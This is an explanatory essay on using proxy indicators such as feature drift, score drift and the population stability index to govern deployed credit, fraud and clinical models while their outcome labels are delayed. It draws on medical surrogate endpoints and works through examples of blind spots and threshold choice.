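# Proxy indicators as evidence in the governance monitoring of deployed machine-learning models

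## Deployed models whose outcomes arrive late or never

A deployed machine-learning model is a statistical rule, learned from past cases, that an organisation uses to make or support decisions about new ones. Banks use such models to grant credit and stop fraudulent payments, and hospitals use them to identify patients whose condition may worsen. Monitoring a model means collecting and analysing data from the running system to judge whether it still works as intended. Ordinary software monitoring, which checks for crashes and slow responses, is not enough. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, that a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while its predictions get worse.

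The obvious way to check a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but in many uses the outcome comes months after the decision or never. Meanwhile, the model's owners look at whether applicants differ from earlier ones, whether the scores have moved, how uncertain the model is, and whether a second model disagrees with it. Each of these is a proxy indicator, a quantity that people observe without knowing the outcome and use as evidence about the model's performance.

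### From application to label

When someone applies for a credit card, the lender collects facts about the applicant from an application form and a credit report. The facts used as inputs to the lender's model are called features. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, lists typical features such as past payment record, current debts, how long the applicant has used credit, and time with the present employer. The model turns these features into a score. In a traditional scorecard, each answer earns points, and the score is the total. Newer models combine the features in ways that are harder to follow, but they still produce one number. In this example, a score of 0.04 means an estimated 4% probability of default. Many commercial scores instead run from 300 to 850, and a high number means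 low risk.

A threshold turns the score into a decision, and lenders often use two. According to *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, most large retail card lenders automatically approve applicants with good scores and reject those with poor ones, while underwriters review the borderline cases. Fraud teams do much the same with card payments. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) lists the three actions as approve, review and block.

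A label, or ground truth, is the true outcome that a prediction is later checked against. For the lender, it is whether the borrower defaulted. *LendNova* (2026), which describes a credit-card risk model, counts an account as bad if it falls 90 days overdue within 18 months of opening, or if the lender declares it uncollectible in that time. The OCC notes that definitions of default vary between banks and usually involve being more than 60 or 90 days late. A borrower who is 70 days late and then catches up has defaulted under a 60-day definition but not under a 90-day one, so the same model could have two different accuracy figures.

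### How long a label takes

The blind period is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. With an 18-month window, a lender at the end of December 2026 has complete labels only for cards opened by the end of June 2025. If it opens 1,000 cards a month, nobody can yet fully check the decisions behind about 18,000 newer accounts.

Labels also arrive unevenly. A borrower who never makes a payment can be 90 days overdue within four or five months, so the lender gets that label early. A borrower who pays on time gets a "good" label only when the window closes. A default rate computed from the final labels available six months after opening would therefore be 100%. Fraud labels are similarly uneven. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), fraudulent transactions come to light quickly, whereas most genuine ones get their label only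 after a fixed period. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes two situations. If neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the outcome, a performance figure computed from the labelled cases is merely out of date. Otherwise, the figure can also be biased.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay in labeling card fraud at 30 to 180 days, the time taken by disputes, investigations and chargebacks (payments reversed at the cardholder's request). The delays measured in one working detection system look much shorter. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within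 a week to ten days.

It takes about ten days to catch most of the frauds that come to light. A bank can more safely label an undisputed payment "genuine" once the time limit for disputing it has passed. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*, the documentation for a dispute-handling product, lists that limit as 120 calendar days for every category of fraud. So within two weeks a bank can learn of many of the frauds it missed, but it may not have a firm fraud rate for about four months.

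In consumer credit, Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months, measured to the loan's maturity. Scoring models often use somewhat shorter windows. The OCC gives a range of six months to two years. *Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) describes the most widely used scores as predicting a 90-day delinquency within the next eight quarters, and VantageScore's *Mortgage FAQs* gives the same two-year window for VantageScore 4.0, one of the main US credit scores. A lender that uses this measure for a three-year loan gets a result a year before the loan matures, but that result doesn't cover what happens in the third year.

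Clinical delays vary most. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, describes labels that lag by months or years. Some of these delays are set by the period the prediction covers. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of predicting death within six months, and *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* covers work that assessed predictions of kidney-disease progression at one and three years. Hospital labels can arrive much sooner. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation, where labels took 24 to 72 hours for a transfer to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for an adverse outcome after a scan, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. "Months to years" therefore fits slow diseases and long-range predictions but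 not clinical models in general.

*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes that a cardholder may not notice a fraud, so some labels never arrive. Other labels are misleading, according to the same survey, because customers also request chargebacks for goods that disappointed them. In hospitals, a label may require someone to read records by hand, and few would pay for that in every case. A lender's own decisions create gaps in its data, because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

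### What the lender measures once labels exist

Suppose the labels have arrived for 1,000 credit cards, and 50 of the borrowers defaulted. The model had marked 80 accounts as likely defaults, and the lender gave these a low credit limit. Of those 80 accounts, 30 did default.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classified correctly, here 930 out of 1,000, or 93%. Precision is the share of the marked cases that were real defaults, 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of the real defaults that the model marked, 30 out of 50, or 60%. A model that marked nobody would be 95% accurate without catching a single default, so accuracy alone is little evidence of how well a model detects rare outcomes. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about four of every 100 accounts with a score of 0.04 will default.

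A model can still rank cases well when its calibration has worsened. Kopanitsa's study examined a system that estimated the risk that an inpatient would deteriorate. The model and its thresholds stayed the same throughout. Its ranking ability, measured as the chance that a patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who did not, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months of use. Its calibration slope, which is ideally 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 over the same period and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

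According to the FDIC manual, most scores on their own only rank borrowers, and the bank has to convert them into default rates for its own customers. If a lender sets its threshold at a 5% risk of default and the accounts just below it default at 9%, the lender will bear the extra losses even if the scores rank borrowers correctly.

### What can change after deployment

Write X for the features of a case and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of features and outcome occurs, and it splits into two factors:

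P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

P(X) describes who applies, and P(Y given X) describes how likely applicants with given features are to default. The model's score is an estimate of that likelihood, learned from old loans. The OCC handbook states the underlying assumption that the people now being scored should not behave markedly differently from those whose records were used to build the model. It adds that a model's ability to tell good risks from bad ones deteriorates over time as consumer behaviour, the economy, and banks' products and marketing change.

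Feature drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs. For example, if the lender starts to advertise at universities, its applicants become younger and have shorter credit histories. The lender can see this change within days because the features are on the application.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), the probability of an outcome given the model's inputs. For example, if rents rise steeply, loan applicants may default more often than applicants with the same income, debts and payment record did two years ago, even though their application forms may look the same.

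Covariate shift and label shift are both assumptions about what has changed and what has stayed the same. Covariate shift is the assumption that P(X) changes while P(Y given X) does not. The university campaign fits it if a student with a given file defaults exactly as often as earlier applicants with that file did. The model's estimate for any given file is then as good as before, but its overall accuracy may still fall if many of the new applicants have the kind of file on which it was always weak.

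Label shift is the assumption that the share of each outcome changes while P(X given Y) stays the same. Suppose a rival lender tightens its rules, and the share of applicants who will default rises from 3% to 6%. On paper, these defaulters look like earlier defaulters, and the good payers look like earlier good payers. By Bayes' rule, each applicant's odds of default are multiplied by (0.06/0.94) ÷ (0.03/0.97), or about 2.06, so a 10% risk becomes about 19%. The model still ranks the applicants correctly, but every probability it gives is too low. Label shift therefore changes P(Y given X) too, but only by multiplying everyone's odds by the same factor, whereas concept shift in general can take any form.

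Authors use different terms. Solozobov, for instance, uses the terms covariate drift, real concept drift and prior probability shift. An event such as a recession usually combines several of these, since it changes both who applies for credit and who repays it.

### Engineers and governance users

Engineers and governance users read the output of monitoring for different purposes. Engineers need to know which feature moved, since when, and whether a data feed has broken, so that they can make technical fixes such as repairing the feed or retraining the model on newer cases. Governance users need to know whether the model may stay in use. Inside a bank, they are the executives, risk committees, model risk officers and compliance teams. Solozobov intends the evidence measures in that paper for the last two groups. Bank supervisors are also governance users. FDIC examiners test whether a bank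 validates its models properly rather than validating the models themselves, so they rely heavily on the bank's records.

In Deng's account of fraud detection, a score ranks payments by suspicion but does not show whether the evidence behind the model is recent and representative enough to let it approve or block payments without an analyst. Two periods with similar scores may call for different policies if the evidence for one is thin or old. In Deng's scheme, the risk owners set the limits on acceptable error and must state in advance how fast they think the error rate could be changing.

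Governance users have roughly four options. They can let the model continue, which the FDIC manual allows where reliable evidence shows that a change in borrowers' behaviour is small and probably brief. They can investigate while it keeps running, for instance by having staff re-examine recent cases. They can restrict its use. For example, the lender might automatically approve only applications with the safest scores and send more applications to underwriters, or stop using the model for students. Or they can withdraw the model and go back to an earlier version or to manual decisions.

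If the lender withdraws a sound model, its underwriters face thousands of extra applications, but if it keeps a failing one, it goes on issuing cards to people who will not repay, and those debts remain after the model is withdrawn. Waiting for certainty is also slow, because regulated firms check any software change at length. Solozobov estimates that confirming a possible problem can take six months or more after it is noticed, including label delay.

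Banks cannot wait for every outcome, so the FDIC manual, whose text dates from 2007, recommends benchmarking, which means comparing a model's output with other data or another method of assessment. The manual recommends this because it gives an earlier reading than outcomes do, but warns that a difference from the benchmark does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. A committee also cannot rely much on the track record of monitoring tools. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluate it in live production.

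When the lender's risk committee meets at the end of December 2026, it has complete labels only up to June 2025. For the 18 months since, it has some early defaults and otherwise only proxy indicators. If those indicators are steady, can the committee conclude that the model still works, or only that nothing it can observe has changed?

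## What a proxy signal is evidence of

Whether steady indicators should reassure the lender's committee depends on how they relate to defaults that nobody has seen yet. IBM's *A guide to monitoring machine learning* gives the usual advice that when true outcomes are slow or impossible to get, a mature team uses proxy metrics that correlate with them. Doctors have long relied on measurements that correlate with outcomes, and some of those measurements misled them badly.

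### Proxy indicators, early outcomes and proxy labels

A quantity becomes a proxy indicator only when someone uses it as evidence about a model's performance. The average income on application forms, for example, is a marketing statistic until someone treats a change in it as a sign that the model may be failing.

If a borrower is already 90 days overdue in the fifth month, that early outcome is a real label and does not have to be inferred, whereas a rise in the average score that month is only a proxy. Solozobov's list of seven kinds of proxy indicator includes projections from early outcomes because they also help to fill the blind period, but these projections rest on real labels and can go wrong in different ways from the other kinds.

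A proxy label is a recorded outcome that a model learns to predict in place of something people care about but cannot observe. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of loan default for creditworthiness, the cost of medical care for medical need, and a supervisor's review for job performance. It uses Y* for the unobserved target and Y for the recorded stand-in. A proxy indicator substitutes for Y only until Y arrives, whereas a proxy label substitutes for Y* permanently. By the end of June 2028, the lender will know which of the cards it opened in December 2026 went bad, but it will still not have observed anyone's creditworthiness.

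Guerdan and colleagues describe five sources of bias in proxy labels. One is measurement error, for example when a bank's payment error makes a reliable borrower look like a defaulter. Another is that the decision can change the outcome. In the earlier example of 1,000 cards, the lender gave low limits to the 80 accounts that the model had marked, and 50 of those did not default. Some of the 50 may have kept up their payments only because the low limit kept their debts small, so a precision of 37.5% may understate how well the model picked out risky borrowers. The other three sources also come from past decisions. Outcomes exist only for the people the lender accepted, some groups are over-represented among them, and underwriters may have acted on facts learned, for example, in a phone call, that affected repayment but were never recorded in the model's data.

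Nobody can test a proxy label against held-out data in the usual way, because Y* is not in any data set. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend indirect checks. One is to train a model on one recorded outcome and see whether it also predicts others that experts consider related. Another is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues in which evaluators imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and consider what concerns would remain. For the lender, one such concern is that an account gets a "good" label even when the borrower makes every card payment by falling behind on the rent.

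### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller, and a treatment that improves the surrogate sometimes improves the outcome too. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) cites the diabetes drug Jardiance, which US regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was approved because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no benefit to patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

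Patients with an irregular heartbeat after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to more than 250,000 Americans a year to suppress the irregularity. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that when a trial with 2,000 patients compared the drugs with a placebo, the drugs tripled the death rate. They probably harmed patients in some way that did not show up in the heart rhythm. The paper repeats an earlier paper's warning that a measure correlated with an outcome is not necessarily a valid substitute for it.

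In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what else a surrogate needs. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, explains, Prentice required that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Prentice's criteria concern rates of failure over time, but in simplified form the main two are:

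P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S)

P(T given S) ≠ P(T)

The lower line is the ordinary correlation, in which the surrogate predicts the outcome. The upper line is much harder to satisfy, because once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment must make no further difference to the outcome. The whole effect of the treatment therefore has to pass through the surrogate. Prentice also required any effect on the surrogate to change the average risk of the true outcome. The heart drugs met the correlation condition but failed the condition in the upper line.

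The result was a surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines this as a case where a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse overall. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all patients have an irregular heartbeat, and that 10% of them die within a year, against 4% of the others. The overall death rate is then 7%. A drug cuts the share of patients with an irregular heartbeat to 10%, which alone would lower the death rate to 4.6%, but it also raises everyone's risk by six percentage points through a separate effect. The death rate therefore rises to 10.6%. Treated patients with an irregular heartbeat still die more often than those without one (16% against 10%), so checking the correlation again would not reveal the problem.

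Fleming and Powers describe a real case of this pattern. The Normal Hematocrit trial gave 1,233 patients with end-stage kidney disease either a standard or a high dose of a drug. In both groups, patients with a higher haematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells occupy) did better. The high dose raised haematocrit, but it also increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%.

For a deployed model, the period takes the place of the treatment. The lender learned what its indicators mean in a period for which it has labels, and it now reads them in a period for which it has none. Prentice's harder condition becomes:

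P(error given indicator and period) = P(error given indicator)

A given proxy reading must correspond to the same chance of error now as it did when both were measured. Hsiao and colleagues study the same problem in medicine, where one study has measured both the surrogate and the outcome and a later study has measured only the surrogate. They think the relation between surrogate and outcome is unlikely to stay exactly the same across studies, and they call a change in it concept shift, the term also used in monitoring.

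One method is to generate many versions of the old relation, each changed by a limited amount, and check how often the treatment is harmful. The lender could do something similar by hand. If its average score is 4%, and its card business loses money once more than 6% of borrowers default, defaults at any given score would have to rise by half before keeping the model lost money. The committee can discuss whether a rise that large is plausible, but it cannot settle the question from its proxies.

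A monitoring team can also cause the paradox. If engineers adjust a model until its scores are distributed as they were last year, they have treated the indicator, as the drugs treated the heartbeat. Steady scores after that adjustment are not evidence that the model correctly predicts who will default.

How much validation an indicator needs depends on what people do with it. Fleming and Powers accept correlation for diagnosing a disease or judging a patient's prospects, but they ask for far more evidence when a measurement replaces the outcome in a definitive trial, as a surrogate endpoint does. A lender that investigates when an indicator moves uses it like a diagnostic test. If the committee renews the model for another year because the indicators are steady, it uses them as surrogate endpoints.

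Even in medicine, few measurements have been shown to be fit for that second use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as still important as ideas but of limited use in practice. Fleming and Powers think the best evidence comes from comparing many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For blood pressure, studies with 500,000 patients in total showed that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicted its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well, and on heart failure poorly. Model monitoring has no evidence on this scale, and its tools have seldom been tested in live production.

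### From changed data to harm

Someone who reads a monitoring report may draw any of four conclusions from it, each stronger than the one before:

1. The data changed.
2. The model's outputs changed.
3. The model's performance fell.
4. The model's decisions harmed people or became unfit for their purpose.

Suppose 20% of the lender's applicants were under 25 last year and 30% are this month. To conclude that the data really changed, the lender has to assume that the difference is too large to be chance and that last year is a fair comparison. If more young people apply every September, the lender should compare a September figure with the previous September's. The data can also change when the applicants haven't, for example if a new web form records dates of birth wrongly.

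The model's outputs therefore changed only if the model gives weight to age, or to factors correlated with age, and other changes do not cancel the effect. The lender can look at the scores to see whether the outputs changed. Everything up to this point can be checked without labels.

A lender cannot tell from a credit model's scores alone whether the model's performance has fallen. Suppose the average predicted default rate has risen from 4% to 6%. If 6% of the new borrowers go on to default, the average is right and the scores rose because the applicants became riskier. If only 4% default, the model has become too pessimistic, and if 9% default, too optimistic. The scores are identical in all three cases, and more data on the inputs will not distinguish them. The lender also needs an assumption about how outcomes depend on the features among the new applicants. It might assume, for example,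 that the model will do as badly on them as it did the last time many students applied.

Concluding that a model's errors cause harm requires further premises about the decisions and the people they affect. Errors matter most where they change a lender's decisions. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted risk below 5%, and the model gives a group of applicants 1% when their real risk is 2%, the error changes none of those decisions. The label must also capture what matters to people, so the problem of proxy labels arises here too.

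A later conclusion in this sequence can become true before an earlier one. Concept shift can lower a model's performance without changing its inputs or outputs. Harm can also grow while measured performance stays stable. Naveed and colleagues describe a recommendation model whose accuracy is stable in offline tests while users become less satisfied or a protected group's outcomes get worse.

### Likelihood ratios and blind spots

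An observation is evidence for a failure if it is more probable when the model is failing than when it is healthy. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio of an alarm = P(alarm given failure) ÷ P(alarm given healthy)

After an alarm, the odds that the model is failing rather than healthy are multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities: that of an alarm if the model is failing and that of an alarm if it is healthy. A ratio of 4 makes the odds four times as high, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. When there is no alarm, the same calculation uses the probabilities of no alarm.

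In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like the lender's, 50 (5%) have a failure that affects the indicator, such as a broken data feed, another 50 have a failure that doesn't, and 900 are healthy. The indicator raises an alarm for 80% of the models with a failure that affects it. Because applicants vary from month to month, it also raises an alarm for 20% of both the healthy models and those with a failure that doesn't affect it.

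| State of the model | Models | Alarm | No alarm | Chance after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that leaves traces | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| Failure that leaves none | 50 | 10 | 40 | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Healthy | 900 | 180 | 720 | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 | 770 | 100% | 100% |

If there is no alarm, the chance of a failure that leaves traces, such as a broken feed, drops from 5% to about 1.3%. The likelihood ratio is 20% ÷ 80%, or 0.25, so silence is useful evidence against this kind of failure. For the traceless failure, the ratio is 80% ÷ 80%, or 1, so silence is not evidence against it. Its odds against a healthy model stay at 1 to 18, and its chance rises slightly, to 5.2%, only because the other kind of failure has become less likely.

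Waiting longer does not rule out a failure that leaves no trace in the indicator. If monthly alarms are independent given the model's state, a long run of quiet months almost rules out the failure that leaves traces, but the probability of the traceless one settles at 50 in 950, or about 5.3%. A more sensitive indicator does not help either, because it adds alarms at the same rate for healthy models and for those with a traceless failure.

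This gives the definition of a blind spot. A blind spot of an indicator is a type of failure that leaves it no likelier to raise an alarm than if the model were healthy:

P(alarm given failure) ≤ P(alarm given healthy)

A blind spot is specific to one indicator and one type of failure, so a second indicator may detect what the first one misses, although some failures leave no trace in any signal computed without labels. In the example, an alarm is equally likely with or without the failure. A failure can also make alarms less likely. Suppose a fault makes the lender's system reuse stored values of one feature from the reference window. That feature then matches the reference better than fresh data would, so alarms become rarer than for a healthy model, and the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that something is wrong.

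The alarm rates are uncertain. A bank can estimate its false-alarm rate from many ordinary months, but it may have seen only a handful of serious failures. If an indicator caught four out of five failures, the observed detection rate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. If the true rate were near the bottom of that range, the absence of an alarm would be only weak evidence that no failure had occurred, even for a type of failure that does leave traces.

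### The case for watching proxies

The general argument for proxy monitoring can be put in five premises:

1. Decisions continue during the blind period.
2. Proxies are available at once.
3. Many failures, broken data feeds above all, leave traces in them.
4. Staff can tell those traces from harmless change often enough.
5. Investigating an alarm costs less than leaving harm undetected.

So an organisation that cannot yet see outcomes should watch proxies and investigate when they move.

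Most deployments continue to make decisions while labels are pending, but the owner has some choice about how many to make and how large they are. A card network has to accept or refuse a payment within moments, whereas a lender could give new customers smaller limits until more labels arrive. The lender could also spend part of its monitoring budget on finding out the true outcomes of some recent cases. The blind period therefore depends partly on policy, and a lender that treats it as fixed may be too quick to accept proxies as the only option.

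Solozobov puts the delay in availability at minutes to hours for score and feature monitoring, and at days to weeks for signals such as complaints and staff overrides. Small samples add to the delay. If a lender has 33 applicants a day and 20% of all its applicants are under 25, the share under 25 on a given day will usually fall between about 6% and 34% by chance alone. With 1,000 applicants the range narrows to roughly 17% to 23%, but collecting them takes a month. Teams may also choose indicators because they are easy to compute. IBM warns of "observability theater", in which 99 of 100 metrics look good but the one that matters does not.

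The premise about traces is well founded for data feeds. In their review, Naveed and colleagues note that data preparation errors can spread unnoticed into otherwise sound models, and that mature tools exist to catch these errors by learning what the data normally look like. If a credit bureau starts sending missing incomes as zeros, the share of zeros might jump from 1% to 30% overnight, which a very simple check would detect.

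Nobody knows what share of all failures leave traces that a proxy could pick up. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had met problems in running systems. The most common theme in their descriptions, at 38%, was problems with the accuracy and correctness of outputs. But people can report only the problems they notice, and failures that leave traces are easier to notice, so incident records probably overstate how often proxies would help. The problem is worse in fraud detection because, as Solozobov points out, fraudsters deliberately make their transactions look legitimate.

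I think the weakest premise is the one about harmless change.

In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers complained most often about alerts that fired when the model was performing adequately. People grew tired of these alerts and silenced them, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. In a later version of the study, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), one engineer described colleagues dreading their on-call shifts. That engineer's company was building another model to hold back the kinds of alerts that staff had rarely acted on. Because such a filter learns from the choices of people tired of alerts, it may hold back some that they should have acted on.

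Hospitals have the same trouble with patient monitors. According to *Veritas-RPM* (2026), often more than 70% of alerts call for no action, and studies have linked frequent alerts to more overrides, slower responses and less trust. The proportion is similar in the worked example, where 180 of the 230 alarms (78%) come from healthy models.

Alarm fatigue also makes silence weaker evidence that nothing has failed. If staff ignore half of the alarms at random, there is a 3.4% chance that a failure that leaves traces has occurred in a month when nobody reacts, compared with 1.3% if staff follow up every alarm. A committee that hears only "no incidents this month" cannot tell which figure applies.

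Investigating alarms can be worth the money even when most of them are false. In the example, 50 of the 230 alarms, or about 22%, come from models that really are failing. If an investigation costs $20,000 and would uncover either kind of failure, it pays for itself on average when finding a failure saves more than about $92,000. A card lender with thousands of accounts could easily lose that much. The burden of running the monitoring is less visible. Practitioners in the 2025 survey said that it added to their workload and strained their systems' resources.

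False assurance is a more serious objection, because its harm does not appear in any budget. In the example, silence lowers the total chance of failure from 10% to 6.5%. If the committee treats that as nearly zero and cancels a check of real outcomes, it may end up worse off than with no monitoring at all. Fleming and Powers describe a similar effect in medicine. When regulators accept a surrogate, trials become smaller and shorter and yield less evidence about safety, so dangerous side effects are more likely to be discovered only after the drug is on sale.

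Proxies provide the strongest evidence of broken data feeds and other sudden input faults. Such faults cause large changes in the indicators and are seldom harmless, and an engineer can often confirm one within hours by comparing the feed with its source, without waiting for labels. Proxies provide the weakest evidence when a committee keeps a model in use because the indicators show little change, while borrowers' behaviour may be changing or fraudsters are trying to look like ordinary customers.

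## Changes in the inputs and in the scores

To notice a broken data feed or a new kind of applicant, an engineer needs to measure how far the latest data have moved from normal. Engineers usually do this by comparing a reference window, which contains past data that the organisation treats as normal, with a current window, which contains data from the latest day, week or month. The same comparison measures changes in an input such as income (feature drift) and in the numbers the model produces (score drift).

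### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts the scores in its reference window and divides them into bands, often of equal size. It then places the current applicants in the same bands, without moving the boundaries, and calculates the share in each. If e is a band's share in the reference window (the expected share) and a is its share now (the actual share), then:

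PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A band adds nothing if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share has risen or fallen, because a − e and ln(a ÷ e) have the same sign.

Suppose the lender has five bands, from the lowest predicted risk to the highest, with 20% of the reference applicants in each. This month more applicants have high scores:

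| Band | Expected (e) | Actual (a) | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 20% | 12% | −0.08 | −0.511 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | −0.04 | −0.223 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 24% | 0.04 | 0.182 | 0.007 |
| 5 (highest risk) | 20% | 28% | 0.08 | 0.336 | 0.027 |

The PSI is the total, about 0.084.

The PSI measures the size of a change but not its direction. If the shares had moved the other way, to 28, 24, 20, 16 and 12%, the PSI would also be 0.084. Suppose the bands have default rates of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9%, which average 4% in the reference window. With the shares in the table, the average rises to about 4.8%, but with the shares reversed it falls to about 3.2%, although the PSI is the same in both cases.

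Movement within a band does not affect the PSI. If one band covers incomes from $30,000 to $50,000, and everyone in it drops from $48,000 to $32,000, the PSI for income stays the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) therefore advises banks to test the ungrouped data too, for an early sign that the customer population is shifting.

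Empty bands cause a different problem, because the formula gives an infinite PSI if nobody falls in a band any more. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that leaves out bands that are now empty. If the riskiest fifth of the lender's applicants disappeared and the other four bands grew to 25% each, that version would give a PSI of only about 0.045. A committee should therefore know how its software treats empty bands.

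### Where the thresholds come from

Many banks do nothing when the PSI is below 0.1, investigate when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is above 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues trace both the index's name and these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. Lewis gave the cut-offs in an example, without connecting them to a sample size or to a defined amount of change in the population. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) similarly criticizes banks for using the cut-offs without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

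Singh (2026) uses the cut-off of 0.2 in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* and calls it the standard industry setting, but cites no source for it. Lewis's cut-offs do not include 0.2.

The PSI formula has a firmer basis, because it is a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This explains the logarithm in the formula, but a bank cannot use it to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

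If the population has not changed and the reference shares are exact, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the number of current cases. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is about 0.18. With five bands and 1,000 applicants, it is about 0.004, and a value above 0.01 would be unusual. If the lender's 0.084 comes from 1,000 applicants, it therefore almost certainly reflects a real change, even though no action is needed under Lewis's cut-offs.

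Singh's experiment simulated 30 days of monitoring. Each day, the software compared a batch of cases with a reference set drawn from the same data, so every alarm was false. With ten bands and a cut-off of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300. A lender with 33 applicants a day would therefore learn almost nothing from a daily ten-band PSI.

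Potgieter and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the 0.25 cut-off. With 50 cases, ten bands and no real change, the PSI crossed the cut-off in 24% of trials. When they introduced a moderate change, with a true PSI of 0.1, the estimate crossed 0.25 in 55% of trials with 50 cases but in only 0.03% with 500. A larger sample gives a more accurate estimate of the true value, which is below 0.25, so the index is working as designed, although they treat the 0.03% as a failure to detect the change. There is no evidence, however, that a bank can safely ignore a change of that size.

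One way to justify a threshold is to calculate how much a shift between bands could change the average default rate. Potgieter and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the largest movement in any band's share that the bank can tolerate. If the default rate within each band stays the same, the average default rate can change by at most that movement multiplied by the sum of the bands' default rates. The lender's five rates add up to 20%, so if no band's share moves by more than five percentage points, the average default rate changes by at most one percentage point. In the table, the largest movement is eight points, which allows a change of up to 1.6 points, and the actual change is about 0.8.

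This is a better basis for a threshold than Lewis's cut-offs because the committee can compare the result with the default rate at which the lender loses money. But it relies on the default rate in each band staying the same, which the lender cannot check until the labels arrive.

### Other ways to compare two sets of data

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic can be calculated from a continuous score without dividing it into bands. For every possible score, the software calculates the share of cases at or below it in each window, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. In the five-band example, 40% of the reference applicants were in the two safest bands, compared with 28% now, so the KS statistic is 0.12. With 1,000 cases in each window, a gap above about 0.06 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test needs values with a natural order, so it does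 not suit a feature such as whether someone applied online, by phone or in a branch, which the PSI can handle.

A bank that tests each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose that in the reference window half of the applicants are under 35, half have large debts, and age and debt are unrelated. If all the large debts now belong to applicants under 35, both shares are still half, so the separate tests don't detect the change.

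Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, an influential early comparison of drift detectors on image data, describe how it works. A formula called a kernel gives every pair of cases a similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. Then:

MMD² = average similarity among old cases + average similarity among new cases − 2 × average similarity between old and new cases

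If the averages are all 0.6, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2, or zero. If the averages within each group stay at 0.6 but the old cases resemble the new ones less, with an average of 0.4, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8, or 0.4. To find out whether a result could be due to chance, the software mixes all the cases, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and calculates how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

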